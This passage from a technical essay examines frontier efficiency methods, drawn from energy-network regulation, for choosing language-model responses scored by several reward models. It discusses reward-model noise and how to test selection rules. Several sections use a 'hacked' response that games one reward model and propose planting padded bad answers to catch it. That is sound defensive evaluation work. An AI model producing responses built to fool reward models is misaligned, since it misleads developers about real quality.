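Oh and Shin cite a comparison by Jradi and Ruggiero in which a flexible stochastic frontier beat another stochastic version of data envelopment analysis in every scenario. But in Oh and Shin's own earlier simulation of budgeting over several periods, data envelopment analysis did better as measurement errors grew. Andor and Hesse (2014) conclude in *The StoNED age* that data envelopment analysis and stochastic frontier analysis are the main rivals when there is no noise, and that StoNED is a promising alternative to stochastic frontier analysis when there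 is.

### What regulators do about errors

Germany has used both methods since 2009 to set cost targets for electricity and gas networks. Badunenko and colleagues put the costs being compared at about €14 billion a year, so even small errors are expensive. The regulator used to calculate four scores for each operator, by applying each method to two measures of cost, and apply the highest.

Testing a frontier score also includes looking for outliers. In their report on the first electricity period, the consultants SUMICSID and EE2 excluded outliers from data envelopment analysis. For gas networks, Frontier Economics (2019) used super-efficiency and Cook's distance, which measures how much a regression changes when one unit is left out.

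In a response on gas networks, the industry associations BDEW, VKU and GEODE (2019) objected to how the regulator had implemented data envelopment analysis and argued that the super-efficiency test distorted the results. In a later response, BDEW, VKU and GEODE (2025) asked for targets that operators could reach and exceed, and listed a minimum efficiency score, the best-of-four rule and the time allowed for removing inefficiency as necessary safeguards. They also wanted a guarantee that an efficient operator could score 100% under every calculation. Stochastic frontier analysis does not provide this guarantee by itself, because its expected shortfall is never exactly zero.

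In December 2025 the regulator announced tighter rules (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025). It will take the better of two averages, one for each costing method, and stop scaling the scores from stochastic frontier analysis. Operators will have three years to remove inefficiency instead of five.

Taking the highest score tends to overestimate performance. If the four scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest is too high by 0.05 on average. If each of the new averages combines two scores, the higher average is too high by only 0.02. But a regulator worries more about scores that are too low, because they can lead to a target that no operator could meet, which may cause losses and disrupt supply. Andor, Parmeter and Sommer (2019), in *Combining Uncertainty with Uncertainty to Get Certainty?*, found in simulations that taking the higher of the two methods' scores minimises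 the risk of underestimating a firm's efficiency and can also make the estimates more precise.

A developer choosing a response usually worries more about sending a hacked one than about missing a good one. The regulator's practice of giving firms the benefit of the doubt is therefore poorly suited to selecting responses, but its outlier tests are worth copying.

The Essential Services Commission's *Local Government* (2017) is a consultant's reply to criticism of an earlier report that had used data envelopment analysis to score local councils in the Australian state of Victoria. Councils and their representatives had objected to the earlier report's choice of inputs and outputs, its lack of data on residents' satisfaction, its lack of models for individual services and its heavy reliance on one method.

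The consultant responded by adding two Bayesian versions of stochastic frontier analysis. One needed a single output, so it combined households, businesses and kilometres of road with equal weights. The report found "no statistical difference" between the methods' results but gave no correlation, so it is hard to tell how closely they agreed. It still called data envelopment analysis far superior, partly because the single-output model's residuals were highly skewed and the other model put no council on the frontier.

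Neither reason is convincing. Shortfall itself can skew residuals, and a stochastic frontier model normally places every unit at least slightly below the frontier. The single-output model's estimates also imply a shortfall-to-noise ratio of about 1.1, a level at which Badunenko and colleagues would not trust the middle of a ranking.

The new methods also left most of the objections unanswered, since none of them used satisfaction data or scored individual services. The same limitation would apply to rewards. If data envelopment analysis and stochastic frontier analysis agree about a group of responses, their agreement is not evidence of whether the reward models are right, because both methods start from the same scores.

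### How noisy reward models are

A developer with gold scores can measure the noise instead of inferring it from skewness. In 2024, Frick and colleagues did this for pass-or-fail tasks. They drew 32 responses to each prompt, dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, and formed pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. The best reward model gave the correct response the higher score in 69% of pairs. Its accuracy was 79% on competition mathematics but 59% on graduate-level science questions. A much larger model, with 340 billion parameters, did no better than chance on programming.

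Current models are probably more accurate than those older ones. A developer can convert the accuracy they measure into a shortfall-to-noise ratio. If the noise is normal, correct responses outscore incorrect ones by an average of √2 × Φ⁻¹(accuracy) noise standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If half the responses are correct, the standard deviation of quality is half that gap.

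| Pairwise accuracy | Average gap, in noise standard deviations | Shortfall-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 69% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 1.19 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 0.91 |
| 99% | 3.29 | 1.64 |

The comparison with the simulations is rough because pass-or-fail quality does not follow a half-normal distribution. Still, even a reward model with 90% accuracy has a ratio below 1, and one with 69% accuracy has a ratio in the range where neither frontier method ranked firms well.

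Averaging reward models raises the ratio. Nine models with 69% accuracy and independent noise would raise it from 0.35 to just over 1, but if the noise in every pair of models had a correlation of 0.5, the ratio would not exceed 0.50 however many models were averaged. If the ratio is well below 1, a developer should not treat frontier scores as measurements of shortfall, although they might still help to pick a response.

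The gold scores should cover the developer's own prompts and responses, because accuracy on a public benchmark can't replace this measurement. Frick and colleagues found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated with worse performance in the language models trained with these reward models.

### Comparison with simpler rules

The most important test is whether the frontier score selects better responses than rules that are easier to compute. The developer should set aside some prompts with gold scores, choose all settings using other prompts, and then compare the frontier score with the mean, the minimum and dominance layers.

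Suppose human raters give B a gold score of 7, A and C a 6, D and E a 4, and the hacked response H a 2. The table shows how four rules perform. Pairwise accuracy covers the 13 pairs whose gold scores differ and counts a tie in the rule's scores as half right. The other columns give the average gold score of the response the rule selects from n of the six responses drawn at random, with ties broken at random.

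| Rule | Pairwise accuracy | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 | n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 77% | 4.83 | 5.40 | 5.83 | 6.22 | 6.61 | 7.00 |
| Minimum | 69% | 4.83 | 5.40 | 5.60 | 6.00 | 6.50 | 7.00 |
| Dominance layers | 65% | 4.83 | 5.03 | 5.12 | 5.16 | 5.21 | 5.25 |
| Data envelopment analysis | 65% | 4.83 | 5.03 | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.08 | 5.00 |

Data envelopment analysis performs best with three responses and gets worse with more, because larger groups are more likely to contain H. Pairwise accuracy would not reveal this, since dominance layers have the same accuracy but keep improving. Frick and colleagues similarly compare the highest point of each reward model's curve with its value at 32 responses, because a gap between the two indicates over-optimisation.

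A developer shouldn't rely on the frontier score if its selections are no better than the mean's, or if their gold score falls at group sizes the developer plans to use. Small tests can't settle either question. Suppose gold scores are pass or fail, and two rules' selections differ in correctness on 20% of prompts. The difference between their success rates then has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 500 prompts and 4 with 120, so a three-point lead would be weak evidence in either case.

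If the rewards measure different qualities, a single gold score would hide the benefit of flexible weights. The developer could instead ask users with different priorities to pick their favourite response, and count how often that response is on the frontier. The frontier score fails this test if a shortlist of the same length, chosen by mean reward, contains the favourites at least as often.

The gold scores also need to be independent of the reward models' errors. If human raters overrate long answers as the reward models do, every rule that rewards length will look better than it is.

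### Changing the data on purpose

Other tests need few or no gold scores, because the developer knows in advance what a sound score should do.

Adding a constant to every score from one Bradley-Terry reward model should not change how a frontier score ranks the responses to a prompt. If the ranking changes, that is a reason not to rely on the frontier score. The directional distance along a fixed direction passes this test, but radial scores fail it. The minimum of uncentred rewards also fails, so simpler rules should be tested too.

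Dropping one reward model at a time shows how much a response's score depends on each model. Without model 1, H's frontier score falls from 1 to 0.125. But the score of C, an honest specialist, also falls from 1 to 0.30 without model 2. A large fall is therefore suspicious only if some of the remaining models measure the same quality as the dropped one. If dropping a model raises the gold score of the selected responses, the developer should stop, because that model is doing more harm than good. Dubouskaya's review suggests keeping a model in doubtful cases, because both frontier methods performed worse when an analyst left out a relevant variable but fairly well when an analyst included an irrelevant one. However, an irrelevant reward is more dangerous than an irrelevant input was in those studies if a response can reach the frontier on that reward alone.

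The developer should also remove each frontier response in turn and rescore the rest. If this changes which remaining responses rank at the top, the selection depends on a single response, and someone should read it before anyone uses the scores. In the example, removing either B or H moves A onto the frontier, so the test doesn't show that B's influence is justified and H's isn't. If the top responses change in a large share of groups, there are too many influential responses to read, and the developer should switch to a partial frontier or a simpler rule.

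The last test is to plant a hacked response in each group and count how often each rule selects it. The response should be a real text, such as a bad answer padded until one reward model overrates it, because made-up scores may not resemble reward models' actual errors. With random tie-breaking, data envelopment analysis would select H a third of the time and dominance layers a quarter, while the mean and the minimum would never select it. If a rule selects no planted response in 300 groups, the true rate is probably below 1%. A rule should not be used if it selects planted responses more often than the mean does, or more often than is acceptable for the application.

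Varying how much the planted response is overrated also helps. If H's score on reward 2 stays at 1, H reaches a frontier score of 1 as soon as its reward 1 score equals A's 8. H would need 11 on reward 1 to match B's mean score, and no score on reward 1 would let it match B's minimum.

Some of the planted responses should be bad ones that every reward model scores highly. X, with rewards of (12, 12), comes first under all four rules, so this failure doesn't help the developer choose between them. It shows that the reward models share an error, and the developer should stop selecting by their scores until a correctness test or a human check can catch that error.
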